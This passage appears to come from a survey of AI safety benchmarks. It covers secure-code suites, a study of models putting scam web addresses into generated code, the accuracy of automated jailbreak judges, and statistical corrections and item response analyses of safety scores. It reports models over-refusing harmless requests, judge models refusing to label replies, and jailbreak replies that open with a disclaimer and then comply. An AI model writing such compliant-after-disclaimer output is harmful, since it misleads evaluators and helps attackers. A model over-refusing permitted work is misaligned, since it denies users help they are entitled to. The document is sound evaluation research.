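*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026), a small experiment on BaxBench, shows why the choice of measure matters. It ran the benchmark's 28 scenarios in one Python framework. Without security advice, 26 backends worked, and 17 of those resisted every exploit. When a tool gave the model security requirements, 21 worked and 18 of those resisted every exploit. The share of working backends that were secure rose from 65% to 86%, but the number of secure, working backends rose by only one. In two further runs with agents, the number of secure, working backends fell slightly. *SoK* (2026), an overview of secure code generation, reports the same pattern for a technique that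 achieved the highest security among working programs, often by breaking code that had worked.

Broken programs can also look secure because they fail before an exploit reaches the vulnerable code. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) gave 450 tasks to each of six recent models, including Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3. Forty replies passed the security tests but failed the functional ones. They got no credit, though some may have been secure. All six models passed the functional tests on only 271 of the 450 tasks.

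*SecRepoBench* (Shen, Dilgren and colleagues, 2025) tests code that models write inside existing projects. Its tasks are drawn from more than 5,000 known vulnerabilities that OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated testing service, had found in open-source software. For each suitable vulnerability, the team removed the part of the function that the developers had later repaired and wrote a neutral description of what it should do. The model writes the missing code, and software then compiles the whole project, runs the developers' tests, and feeds the program the input that originally made it crash.

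The benchmark has 318 tasks from 27 C and C++ projects, covering 15 types of security weakness. The team renamed a variable in each task to keep models from reproducing the published repair from memory. They saw some verbatim copying before this change and none after.

Of 29 models working alone, GPT-5 did best, with 39.3% of completions both correct and secure. The best of 15 agents, OpenHands with OpenAI's o3, reached 53.5%. Shen and colleagues conclude that agents mostly gain by writing more code that works. GPT-5's results fit this:

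| GPT-5 | Passes functional tests | Passes security test | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 54.1% | 61.3% | 39.3% |
| In OpenHands | 79.6% | 66.0% | 51.3% |

When GPT-5 was used alone, 22% of its completions passed the crash test but failed the functional tests, so a benchmark without functional tests would have counted them as secure. Among GPT-5's working completions, the secure share fell from 73% alone to 64% in OpenHands. For Gemini 3 Pro, it rose from 57% to 68%, so agents don't consistently make working code safer.

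| Suite | Tasks | CWE weaknesses | Detection | Best joint score in the original paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberSecEval | 1,916 samples | 50 | static | not measured |
| CWEval | 119 | 31 | dynamic | 50% (GPT-4o, one attempt) |
| BaxBench | 392 | 14 | dynamic | 62% correct, before exploits |
| SecRepoBench | 318 | 15 | dynamic | 53.5% (OpenHands with o3) |

Writing exploits by hand is slow, so *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) uses GPT-5 to write new scenarios, tests and exploits in the style of BaxBench. It has produced 40 scenarios.

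### Scam addresses in generated code

In November 2024, a user asked ChatGPT for a program to buy cryptocurrency on a popular trading site. The code sent his wallet's private key to a web address run by criminals, and he lost about $2,500. The criminals had posted documentation for their fake service on sites that programmers use, and language models can learn from such pages in training.

In *Scam2Prompt*, Chen, Saba and colleagues (2025) tested how often language models write code containing malicious web addresses. They took about 307,000 addresses from two databases of known scams and found 28,570 pages that still loaded. Three language models read the pages and wrote programming requests that such a page might answer. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3) then wrote the code, and three scam-detection services checked every address in it. On average, 4.2% of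 the programs contained a malicious address.

The researchers kept the requests that had drawn a malicious address from all four models, and three of them checked by hand that a developer might plausibly ask each one. The resulting set, Innoc2Scam-bench, had 1,559 prompts in its first version, and newer models included scam addresses for 12.7% to 43.8% of them, according to Young and Moody. The version published in 2026 has 1,377 prompts, with rates from 12.9% to 47.3%:

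| Model (2025) | Scam address, all prompts | Blocked by a content filter | Scam address, completed replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.9% | 40.2% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5 | 22.0% | 1.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.3% | 8.4% | 37.8% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 43.4% | 1.3% | 44.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.4% | 0.1% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 45.6% | 0.2% | 45.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 47.3% | 0.9% | 47.9% |

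Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead over GPT-5 comes mostly from blocking 40% of the requests. Among completed replies, the difference is not statistically significant.

These rates are a poor guide to everyday use. Chen and colleagues call the set a stress test, because they selected prompts on which four models had already failed. Even the 4.2% comes from prompts modelled on scam pages. The 342 prompts that name a scam address or domain are also hard to call "innocuous". Without them, GPT-5's rate falls slightly to 20.6%, the other six models' rates rise, and the range becomes 13.8% to 48.8%.

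Chance probably also affected which prompts were selected. GPT-4o had produced a malicious address for every one of them, but its rate in a later comparison was 50%. Giving it web search and telling it to check each address reduced the rate to 29%. Among general-purpose safety filters, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged none of about 3,450 malicious programs, and Llama Guard 3 flagged 8%. Chen and colleagues recommend the simpler remedy of checking every address against a scam database before the user sees the code.

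### Whether these are harmfulness benchmarks

Young and Moody left benchmarks such as SecRepoBench out of their review of thirteen malicious-code sets. They argue that refusing malicious requests and avoiding insecure code are different tasks, with different prompts, labels and sources of danger (deliberate misuse or accident). Insecure code is also largely a failure of skill, and it causes harm only after someone deploys it and someone else attacks it.

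The case for including these suites is that insecure code causes users and their customers the same loss however the model failed. Far more people ask for web pages than for ransomware, so a modest rate of insecure code could do more damage than a high rate of compliance with criminal requests. The suites also fit the plain meaning of "benchmarks for harmful outputs", because they have fixed prompts and a fixed method of scoring replies for harm. Young and Moody do not apply their boundary strictly, since their criteria call for tests of refusal but they include Scam2Prompt, whose requests are benign.

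It makes sense to count these suites as harmfulness benchmarks but report them separately. The case for including Scam2Prompt is strongest, because the code models write for its prompts can send a user's money to a criminal the first time it runs.

Averaging their scores with refusal rates would be a mistake, because a refusal is the right answer in one kind of test and a failure in the other. Suppose one model refuses 95% of requests for malware and writes correct, secure code for 40% of ordinary requests, and another has the two figures reversed. Both average 67.5%, though the first usually fails at ordinary coding requests and the second writes malware for most people who ask. CyberSecEval's pass rate makes the problem worse because a refusal contains no insecure code and therefore passes, so a model that refused every message would average 100%.

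## How accurate the automated judges are

Benchmarks that run code can check what a program did, but most other scores depend on a judge that reads replies, and judges can disagree widely. In *LLMs Caught in the Crossfire*, the paper that introduced MalwareBench, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) had three language models judge the same replies from 29 models. The average refusal rate was 45% with GPT-4o as the judge, 63% with GPT-4o mini and 41% with Llama 3.3 70B.

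### Four kinds of judge

| Judge | What it reads | What it returns | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | the reply, for stock refusal phrases | refused or not | counts nonsense as compliance |
| Trained classifier | usually the request and the reply | a harm label | misses harms outside its training |
| General language model with a rubric | request, reply and written instructions | a label or a score | declines to judge, or draws the line in an unexpected place |
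| People | the same, with guidelines | a label or a rating | disagree on borderline replies |

A trained classifier judges replies by the categories it learned. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety for Whom?* that Meta's classifier Llama Guard 3 covers elections only as false information about electoral systems. It has no category for targeted political persuasion. They still use it to score harmful replies on three benchmarks because it is a standard tool.

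A general language model can apply any definition in its instructions, but its safety training can make it refuse to judge. When Xie and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B to reason step by step before labelling replies, its kappa against human labels was −0.51. The model often refused to label a reply because the request was harmful, and the researchers counted these refusals as disagreement. A company can also change or withdraw a closed model, and then nobody can repeat the measurement exactly.

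Researchers check automated judges against human ratings. Souly and colleagues spent $2,500 on five ratings for each of 1,361 replies, or about $1.84 per reply. At that price, labelling the replies in SORRY-Bench's test of 56 models would cost about $45,000.

Replies that begin with a disclaimer and then comply are known to mislead automated judges. To test for this, Mazeika and colleagues told a model without safety training to open with a refusal and then do what the user had asked. They also collected harmless replies from an unrelated dataset and harmful replies to different requests. A judge should count only the replies that open with a refusal and then comply as successful attacks.

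| Judge | Disclaimer, then harm | Unrelated harmless reply | Harmful reply to another request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 45.2% correct | 28.2% | 35.2% |
| Llama Guard | 50.8% | 99.0% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4 with a rubric | 89.0% | 100% | 78.7% |
| HarmBench classifier | 95.7% | 98.0% | 93.4% |

Keyword matching did worse than chance on all three types of reply. It counted most of the unrelated harmless replies as successes because they contained no apology. Llama Guard missed half the harmful replies that began with a disclaimer, and GPT-4 sometimes counted harmful text that didn't answer the request as a success. The HarmBench classifier did best, though its developers also designed the test.

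Even a perfectly accurate judge's results depend on how harm is defined. Under Mazeika and colleagues' rules, a program with errors counts as harmful if the model clearly tried to write the harmful program, but a reply with only comments or instructions does not. The rule for copyright is stricter. Software compares short overlapping chunks of the reply with the protected text, and the reply counts as harmful only if the match is close.

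### StrongREJECT's scoring rule

Souly and colleagues wanted a score for how much a reply helps the attacker. In StrongREJECT, a language model reasons about the reply, decides whether it is a refusal, and rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5. The score is:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. Software subtracts 1 from each rating and divides the result by 4, so the rescaled ratings run from 0 to 1.

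Suppose a user asks how to break into a stranger's car. The reply warns that theft is a crime, then names a suitable kind of tool and gives rather vague steps. The judge might record no refusal, 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness. These ratings rescale to 0.75 and 0.5, so the score is 1 × (0.75 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.625. A cheerful reply with no information would get 1 on both ratings and a StrongREJECT score of 0, though a keyword judge would count it as a success. But neither rating measures correctness, so detailed, confident instructions that don't work could still score well.

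To check the rule, Souly and colleagues collected replies from GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2 70B and Dolphin, using 60 of their questions and 17 attacks. They included Dolphin, which has no safety training, because few of the attacks worked on the other three. Five hired labellers rated each reply from 1 to 5 for how fully the attack had succeeded. The reference score was the median rating, rescaled to 0–1.

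| Judge | Average error, with sign | Average size of error | Same, on replies people rated harmful | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | +0.484 | 0.580 | 0.372 | −0.394 |
| Yes-or-no refusal question | +0.354 | 0.407 | 0.254 | −0.291 |
| PICT (a harm-category prompt) | +0.232 | 0.291 | 0.278 | 0.101 |
| GPT-4 Judge | +0.208 | 0.262 | 0.212 | 0.157 |
| PAIR's judge | +0.152 | 0.205 | 0.224 | 0.249 |
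| OpenAI moderation tool | −0.161 | 0.197 | 0.761 | −0.103 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.013 | 0.090 | 0.239 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT, small fine-tuned model | −0.023 | 0.084 | 0.244 | 0.900 |
| StrongREJECT, GPT-4o mini with rubric | +0.012 | 0.077 | 0.196 | 0.846 |

The last column compares how the judges and the people ranked the attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The negative value for keyword matching means that the attacks it ranked highest tended to be the ones that people ranked lowest. A researcher who used it to pick the most dangerous attack would probably have picked a weak one.

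The published errors imply that people rated about three quarters of the replies completely harmless, which lowers the average error of judges that rarely flag anything. OpenAI's moderation tool missed most of the harm, yet its average error over all replies was slightly smaller than that of PAIR's judge. StrongREJECT had a smaller average error than the HarmBench classifier, but the difference is uncertain because their 95% intervals overlap.

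### The same judge on different replies

Mazeika and colleagues trained their classifier, a version of Llama 2 13B, to imitate GPT-4. In each of 15 rounds, both models labeled 10,000 to 15,000 replies, and the team added the replies where the models' labels differed to the training data and retrained from the original model. The finished classifier matched the majority human label on 93.2% of about 600 replies, compared with 88.4% for GPT-4 using PAIR's instructions and 69.9% for keyword matching. The 93.2% is probably a little high, because the team had used the same 600 replies to tune the GPT-4 instructions that produced the training labels.

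It did worse in JailbreakBench's comparison of six judges. Chao and colleagues used 200 replies to adversarial prompts, which three experts labelled with about 95% agreement, and 100 harmless examples from XSTest. The published error rates fit a set of 110 harmful and 190 harmless examples, which is enough to calculate kappa and compare it with SORRY-Bench's:

| Judge | Agreement with people | Harmless replies flagged | Harmful replies missed | Kappa, JailbreakBench (calculated) | Kappa, SORRY-Bench |
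|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% | 0.33 | – |
| HarmBench classifier | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% | 0.80 | – |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% | 0.81 | 0.72 |

Chao and colleagues attribute the HarmBench classifier's false alarms largely to the XSTest examples. They chose Llama 3 70B as JailbreakBench's judge because it did about as well as GPT-4 and anyone can download it.

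Llama Guard 2's kappa fell from 0.74 on one set to 0.39 on SORRY-Bench. Part of the drop is probably because SORRY-Bench includes subjects such as unqualified legal advice, which a general safety classifier may not treat as harmful. A judge's good result on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that it works on another.

SORRY-Bench's comparison is the largest of these studies. Six of the researchers labelled 16 replies to each of the 440 requests, eight to the plain wording and eight to rewritten versions. They judged 30.4% of the 7,040 replies harmful. (Stanford AIMS Lab gives 7,200, which fits 16 replies to each of the 450 items in its version.) The rewritten requests drew replies that are hard to judge, such as a translated request repeated back to the user, or a bulleted list that looks helpful but isn't.

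SORRY-Bench used 2,640 human labels to train automated judges and 4,400 to test them. GPT-4o with instructions alone reached a kappa of 0.79 and took about 260 seconds to judge one model's 440 replies. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and several small open models reached 0.81 to 0.84. The fine-tuned Mistral 7B, which became the benchmark's judge, took about 11 seconds to judge the same number of replies. Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict lowered the kappa of most models, including GPT-4o.

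The fine-tuned judges had an advantage over the rest because the same people labeled their training and test replies, and both sets of replies answered the same 440 requests. Their scores show that a small model can learn one team's rules, but not how well it would judge replies to new requests.

### What the MalwareBench check measured

Li and colleagues checked their three judges against three experts' labels for 300 replies. The experts marked whether the model refused and, if it didn't, rated the reply's quality from 1 (irrelevant) to 4 (complete code that does what the user asked).

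| Share of the 300 replies | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match with the experts | 67.67% | 53.00% | 40.33% |
| Match when levels 1–2 and 3–4 are merged | 80.33% | 67.33% | 69.33% |
| "Consistency" | 89.67% | 74.00% | 87.00% |
| "False negatives" | 7.33% | 24.67% | 3.00% |
| "False positives" | 3.00% | 1.33% | 10.00% |

Young and Moody report that GPT-4o agreed with manual labels for 80.3% of replies, but this figure uses a looser definition of a match. GPT-4o gave exactly the same label as the experts for about two thirds of the replies.

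The last three rows of each column add up to 100%, so "consistency" appears to be agreement on whether the model refused, and the two error rates appear to be shares of all 300 replies. A false negative rate is normally a share of only the harmful replies, so these figures can't be used directly in the correction described below.

The judges' errors help to explain why their refusal rates differ. GPT-4o mini seems to have labeled 74 answered requests as refusals and missed four real refusals, a net overcount of 23 percentage points. Correcting for this lowers its refusal rate from 63% to 40%. The same adjustment lowers GPT-4o's rate from 45% to 41%. Llama 3.3 undercounted refusals, and its adjusted rate is 48%, so the three rates still don't agree.

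The measured refusal rate depended on the judge far more for some models than for others. OpenAI's o1 had a refusal rate of 76% to 79% across the three judges, while the rate for StarCoder2 15B, an older coding model, ranged from 27% to 74%. StarCoder2's quality scores were low, so many of its replies were probably incoherent, and the judges may have differed in whether they counted such replies as refusals.

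### Judges in 2025 and 2026

Some recent checks found very high agreement between automated judges and human experts. *DoubtProbe* (2026) compared several large models with the majority verdict of three experts on a sample of 50 replies per type of attack. GPT-4o did best, with an agreement of 0.983. The experts' agreement with one another was 0.991, which suggests that the replies were easy to label.

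In *GuidedBench* (2025), two experts labelled 700 replies and agreed on 93.4% of them. GPT-4o agreed with one expert on 92.5% and with the other on 88.5%, while DeepSeek-V3 agreed with them on 97.1% and 94.9%. DeepSeek-V3 matched each expert more often than the experts matched each other. When a judge is this accurate, its remaining "errors" may be the experts' mistakes, and this kind of check can't distinguish them from the judge's own.

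*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) tested its judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on hard cases, choosing prompts where the judge had given different labels to the replies of two similar models. It reports human agreement with the judge's harm labels on 91% of 80 replies, and with its labels for refusals of harmless requests on 79% of 104. Al Hasan and Biswas had found that judges agree better on refusals than on harm, but agreement was lower on refusals here because the sample favoured borderline ones.

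Small open models can be very poor judges. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared three of them and the HarmBench classifier with the majority of human labels on 596 replies. The published figures imply that people found about 270 of these harmful, so it is possible to work out the rate each judge would have reported for the same replies:

| Judge | Harmful replies caught | Flags that were correct | Harmful-response rate it would report |
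|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 97.4% | 83.5% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 64.8% | 81.0% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17.4% | 94.0% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 5.9% | 88.9% | 3% |

A team that used Qwen2.5 3B as its judge could report that 3% of replies were harmful when people would judge 45% of them harmful. This undercount isn't apparent from the model's overall accuracy of 57%, because more than half the replies were harmless and it labeled nearly all of those correctly.

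A judge's accuracy also depends on which model wrote the replies. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of attacks over several turns, a GPT judge agreed with people especially poorly on replies from DeepSeek and Qwen3. Llama Guard agreed with people better on harmful replies, but it also flagged many harmless ones. Judges can also fail on unfamiliar prompts. In their paper on the prompt bank, Young and Moody cite a test of safety classifiers in which one classifier's accuracy was more than 50 percentage points lower on new attacks than on public benchmark prompts.

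There is less evidence on other languages. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that people judged 136 of 300 replies in ten languages unsafe, while GPT-4o judged 150 unsafe. The paper describes these results as closely consistent, but it publishes only the totals, which can be similar even if people and GPT-4o disagreed about many individual replies. In a separate comparison of 3,150 replies, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 respectively found nine and eight unsafe replies in English, 34 and 49 in Korean, and 33 and 46 in Javanese. None of these studies tested a flagship model from 2026 as a judge.

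### Why a small error rate distorts a low score

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful replies that it flags, also called recall. Its specificity is the share of harmless replies that it passes. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out how they determine the measured rate:

measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

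If a model gives harmful replies to 5% of requests, 500 of 10,000 replies are harmful. A judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 450 of these, plus 475 of the 9,500 harmless replies. That makes 925 flagged replies, so the measured rate is 9.25%, and more than half of the flagged replies are harmless.

If the developer reduces the true rate from 5% to 1%, the measured rate falls only from 9.25% to 5.85%, so a fivefold improvement looks like a reduction of about a third. A model that never gave a harmful reply would still score 5%. The same judge understates high rates, giving 56% when the true rate is 60%. Its false alarms and missed harmful replies cancel out only when the true rate is one third.

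Solving the equation for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language-model judges:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.0925 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0425 ÷ 0.85 = 5%.

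The simpler correction used earlier for CyberSecEval, measured rate × precision ÷ recall, works only if precision was measured on replies with about the same share of harm. The example judge has a precision of 95% on a set that is half harmful but only 49% when 5% of replies are harmful. Using the 95% to correct the measured rate of 9.25% would give 9.7%, which is further from the true rate of 5% than the uncorrected figure.

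### When the correction fails

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the Rogan–Gladen formula assumes a judge that does better than random guessing. The formula's denominator is zero for a judge that guesses at random. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a small denominator magnifies every error in the numerator. For Qwen2.5 3B in the 596-reply test, the denominator is about 0.053, so each percentage point of error in the measured rate would move the corrected rate by about 19 points.

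The corrected rate is negative whenever the measured rate is lower than the share of harmless replies that the judge flags, as *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out for medical tests. For example, JailbreakBench's judge flagged 11.6% of harmless replies in the validation study but measured a 0% attack success rate for two attacks on Llama 2 7B, which would give a corrected rate of −14%. The judge evidently makes almost no mistakes on plain refusals, and its false alarms come from trickier replies. Specificity depends on the mix of replies, so a figure from a hard validation set doesn't suit a test in which most replies are short refusals.

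A measured rate of zero is especially hard to interpret. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns in customer-transaction agents and reported a 0% failure rate for one batch. If specificity is perfect, the correction formula leaves 0% unchanged whatever the judge's sensitivity, so only human labels could show how many failures there were.

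The paper also warns against measuring sensitivity in one unit and the rate in another. The same mistake is easy to make with attacks that continue until the judge records a success. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false success in 30 harmless replies to the same request is 79%. A correction based on single replies would miss most of this error.

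A judge's sensitivity and specificity are estimates, often from few labels. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) checked a GPT-4 judge on 100 replies. The judge agreed with the majority of three experts on 92% of them, missed 13.2% of the harmful replies and flagged 4.8% of the harmless ones. Those rates fit 38 harmful and 62 harmless replies, with three false alarms. The 95% interval for the false alarm rate is 1.7% to 13.3%. If this judge flagged 9.25% of a model's replies, the corrected rate of harmful replies would be 5.4%, but it would be 8.9% if the false alarm rate were 1.7%, and negative if it were 13.3%. Estimating a false alarm rate near 5% to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 harmless replies with human labels.

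Reusing one set of labels for every model would spread that cost, but it assumes that the judge makes the same errors on all of them, which the MultiBreak and StarCoder2 results contradict. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also examines a method called PPI++, which starts from human labels on a sample of the tested model's own replies. In its simplest form:

estimated rate = human rate in the sample + (judge's rate on all replies − judge's rate in the sample)

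Suppose people find 5% of a random sample harmful, while the judge flags 9% of the sample and 9.25% of all the replies. The estimate is 5% + (9.25% − 9%) = 5.25%. The judge's general tendency to flag too much cancels out, and the formula doesn't require knowing the judge's sensitivity or specificity. However, people must label a new sample of replies for every model on the list.

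## What the scores measure and when they can be compared

Even when the judge makes no errors, a score can measure something other than what its name suggests. Researchers check for this by running many models on many benchmarks and studying the pattern of results.

### Eight suites and three traits

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran what they believe is the largest analysis of this kind. They sent the prompts from eight suites to 192 chat models, collected one reply per prompt from each model at temperature 0, and scored each reply with its suite's own judge. Two of the four authors work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

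Item response theory comes from human exams. A percentage score treats every question as equal, whereas this method uses the whole table of answers to estimate how hard each question is and how able each test-taker is. For a safety suite, the formula is:

chance of a safe reply = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the prompt's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, which is how sharply the prompt separates models with ability above b from models with ability below it. Suppose two models have abilities of 0.5 and −0.5 and a prompt has a difficulty of 0. If its discrimination is 3, the models reply safely 82% and 18% of the time. If its discrimination is 0.5, they do so 56% and 44% of the time, so a reply is much weaker evidence of which model is safer. A prompt that every model handles safely provides no such evidence. Removing these prompts, and those without usable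 replies, reduced the collection from 5,255 prompts to 5,067.

The team fitted the formula to each suite separately, which gave each model eight abilities. They then used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying traits that could explain why the abilities rise and fall together. One trait explained 47% of the variation between models, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. They settled on three:

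| Trait | Suites | How the suites judge replies |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, Adversarial Humanities Benchmark, and OR-Bench's hard subset in reverse | language models |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | other trained models |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC-Bench | phrase matching |

The evidence is strongest for refusal strictness. Models' abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated at 0.89, and both correlated at about −0.7 with ability on OR-Bench's hard subset, where the right response is to answer. Models that refuse harmful requests more often therefore tend to refuse harmless ones more often too, as Cui and colleagues had found.

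The other two traits are less certain. Do-Not-Answer is a list of harmful requests, so its grouping with a test of common falsehoods is odd. The three groups also match the three kinds of judge exactly, so part of the pattern may come from how the suites score replies. Rescoring every reply with one judge would show whether it does. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that the names only summarise which suites go together, and that they cannot clearly tell from their data whether there are two traits or three.

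### Redundant suites

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench largely reward the same behaviour, though they share few prompts. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) pooled 1,973 prompts from HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AdvBench, StrongREJECT and OR-Bench's hard subset, and removing duplicates left 1,946. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench are therefore useful as a check on each other, but including both in an average distorts it by giving the same behaviour extra weight.

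For example, suppose a developer makes a model refuse more requests of every kind. Its scores rise by 10 points on each of the three suites that reward refusal and fall by 20 points on OR-Bench's hard subset. The average of the four scores rises by 2.5 points, even though the model lost twice as many points on harmless requests as it gained on each suite of harmful ones.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues advise evaluators to report distinct traits separately, to justify the weights in any combined score, and to check whether a new benchmark measures anything that existing ones don't.

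They also used the method to shorten the tests. For each trait, they chose 25 prompts and compared the resulting ranking of models with that from the full suites. The rank correlations were 0.94 for refusal strictness, 0.83 for truthfulness and 0.89 for contextual harm. With 25 random prompts, the correlations were 0.90, 0.67 and 0.87, so careful selection mattered mainly for truthfulness.

Adaptive testing, which chooses each prompt based on the model's earlier replies, was more accurate than random selection for very short tests. Ten adaptive prompts estimated scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench's hard subset with 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones. Ten prompts are 1% to 3% of each of these suites. With 50 prompts, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight suites. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies the same formula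 to six safety suites for the same purpose. Because a short test estimates the full suite's score, it also reproduces any flaws in that score.

### Saturated suites

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined the 81 models on the HELM Safety leaderboard, which includes four sets of harmful requests. Nearly every model passed nearly every prompt in SimpleSafetyTests, the unsafe questions from XSTest, and Anthropic's red-teaming prompts, with average pass rates between 92% and 94%. Only HarmBench, with an average pass rate of 67%, still separated the models well.

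Averaging saturated sets with others on a leaderboard makes differences between models look smaller. If two models score 93% on each of the three saturated sets, but 90% and 50% on HarmBench, their averages are about 92% and 82%, so a 40-point gap becomes a 10-point gap. A saturated set can still be useful for checking weaker models, or for confirming that an update hasn't broken a basic safeguard.

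HarmBench's score has a different problem because it seems to combine more than one ability. Stewart and colleagues used item response theory to predict replies they had held back from the analysis. A statistical model with separate abilities for standard, contextual and copyright requests had a lower prediction error (log-loss) than the best one with a single ability, at 0.258 compared with 0.322. The copyright requests stood out most, probably because reproducing a protected text depends on whether the chat model memorised it as well as on whether it refuses. Without them, two abilities still predicted better than one, but the gap was smaller (0.278 compared with 0.293).

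The mixture of request types can also create apparent differences between developers. Stewart and colleagues matched OpenAI and Anthropic models by overall ability on HarmBench and still found 13 of 398 requests on which the companies' models behaved differently. When they matched models separately within each of the three types of request, only one remained. This drop is limited evidence that the mixture caused the other differences, because the groups had just 21 and 11 models, and matching within a type can hide real differences between the companies. The results also depend on HELM's two language-model judges, and Stewart and colleagues counted a reply as a pass only if both judges gave it full marks.

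Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' version of HarmBench has 296 prompts, which is consistent with the text portion minus its 100 copyright requests. Leaving those requests out may be why it measured refusal well in their analysis.

### Safety scores that follow general capability

A model can also score better on a safety benchmark just because it is more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how often this happens. They combined 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into a capability score for each of 26 chat models, then calculated the rank correlation between these scores and the models' scores on safety benchmarks. They reversed some scores so that higher always meant safer.

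| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common falsehoods | 0.81 |
| BBQ, questions with a clear answer | social bias | 0.77 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | social bias | −0.37 |
| HarmBench, three kinds of attack | resisting adversarial prompts | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Sycophancy | not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
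| WMDP, three subjects | lacking knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks | −0.81 to −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. By that standard, ETHICS and TruthfulQA are hardly distinct from capability tests. Ren and colleagues conclude that about half of the safety benchmarks they examined correlate closely with capability. They call it "safetywashing" when a developer presents a gain in capability as progress on safety.

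This matters for published safety claims because TruthfulQA and BBQ were the two open datasets that developers used most in Röttger and colleagues' review. A BBQ score is also hard to interpret without knowing which half of the benchmark it comes from, because the two halves had opposite correlations. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for presenting results on the clear-answer half as evidence of safety.

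Resistance to adversarial prompts was a separate property, and more capable models tended to be slightly worse at it. With 26 models, however, a correlation must be at least about 0.39 in size to be significant at the 5% level, and only one of the three attacks had a correlation that large. Ren and colleagues recommend that new safety benchmarks report their correlation with capability, but they don't claim that a low correlation makes a benchmark good. Random scores would have a low correlation too.

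Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' larger study agrees with this in one respect, since their truthfulness trait had almost no correlation with refusal strictness (0.01). They ran no capability tests, so their results don't show whether the same benchmarks still track capability in newer models.

### The severity and variety of failures

Refusal and attack success rates do not measure what a harmful reply contains. In *HarmProfile*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected more than 80,000 harmful outputs from 23 recent models, in 15 categories of harm. They elicited these outputs without adversarial prompts, by giving the models tasks that looked like routine software work but led them to write harmful material.

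Ma and colleagues gave each model two scores. The severity score is the average of the model's StrongREJECT score and the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o mini rated its output more harmful than another model's. The variety score combines differences in wording, meaning and topic. They compared both scores with the models' ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies.

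Variety increased with capability (r = 0.55, p = 0.018). The correlation for severity was weaker and not statistically significant (r = 0.35, p = 0.149), although the paper's abstract says that both grow with capability. The p-values imply that only 18 of the 23 models had ratings. With so few models, the 95% interval for the severity correlation is −0.14 to 0.70, which is consistent with either no trend or a strong one. Severity also varied unevenly across five sizes of the Qwen 3.5 model. It was 0.45 for the smallest, 0.40 for the second smallest, 0.66 for the middle one and 0.63 for the largest.

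The trend in variety may not show that more capable models are more dangerous, because the instructions asked for varied and increasingly challenging examples, and more capable models generally follow instructions better. The score also depends on how the researchers prompted the model. In one category, a DeepSeek model stopped producing new topics after about 3,000 outputs, but when Ma and colleagues supplied 100 more topics, it wrote about all of them.

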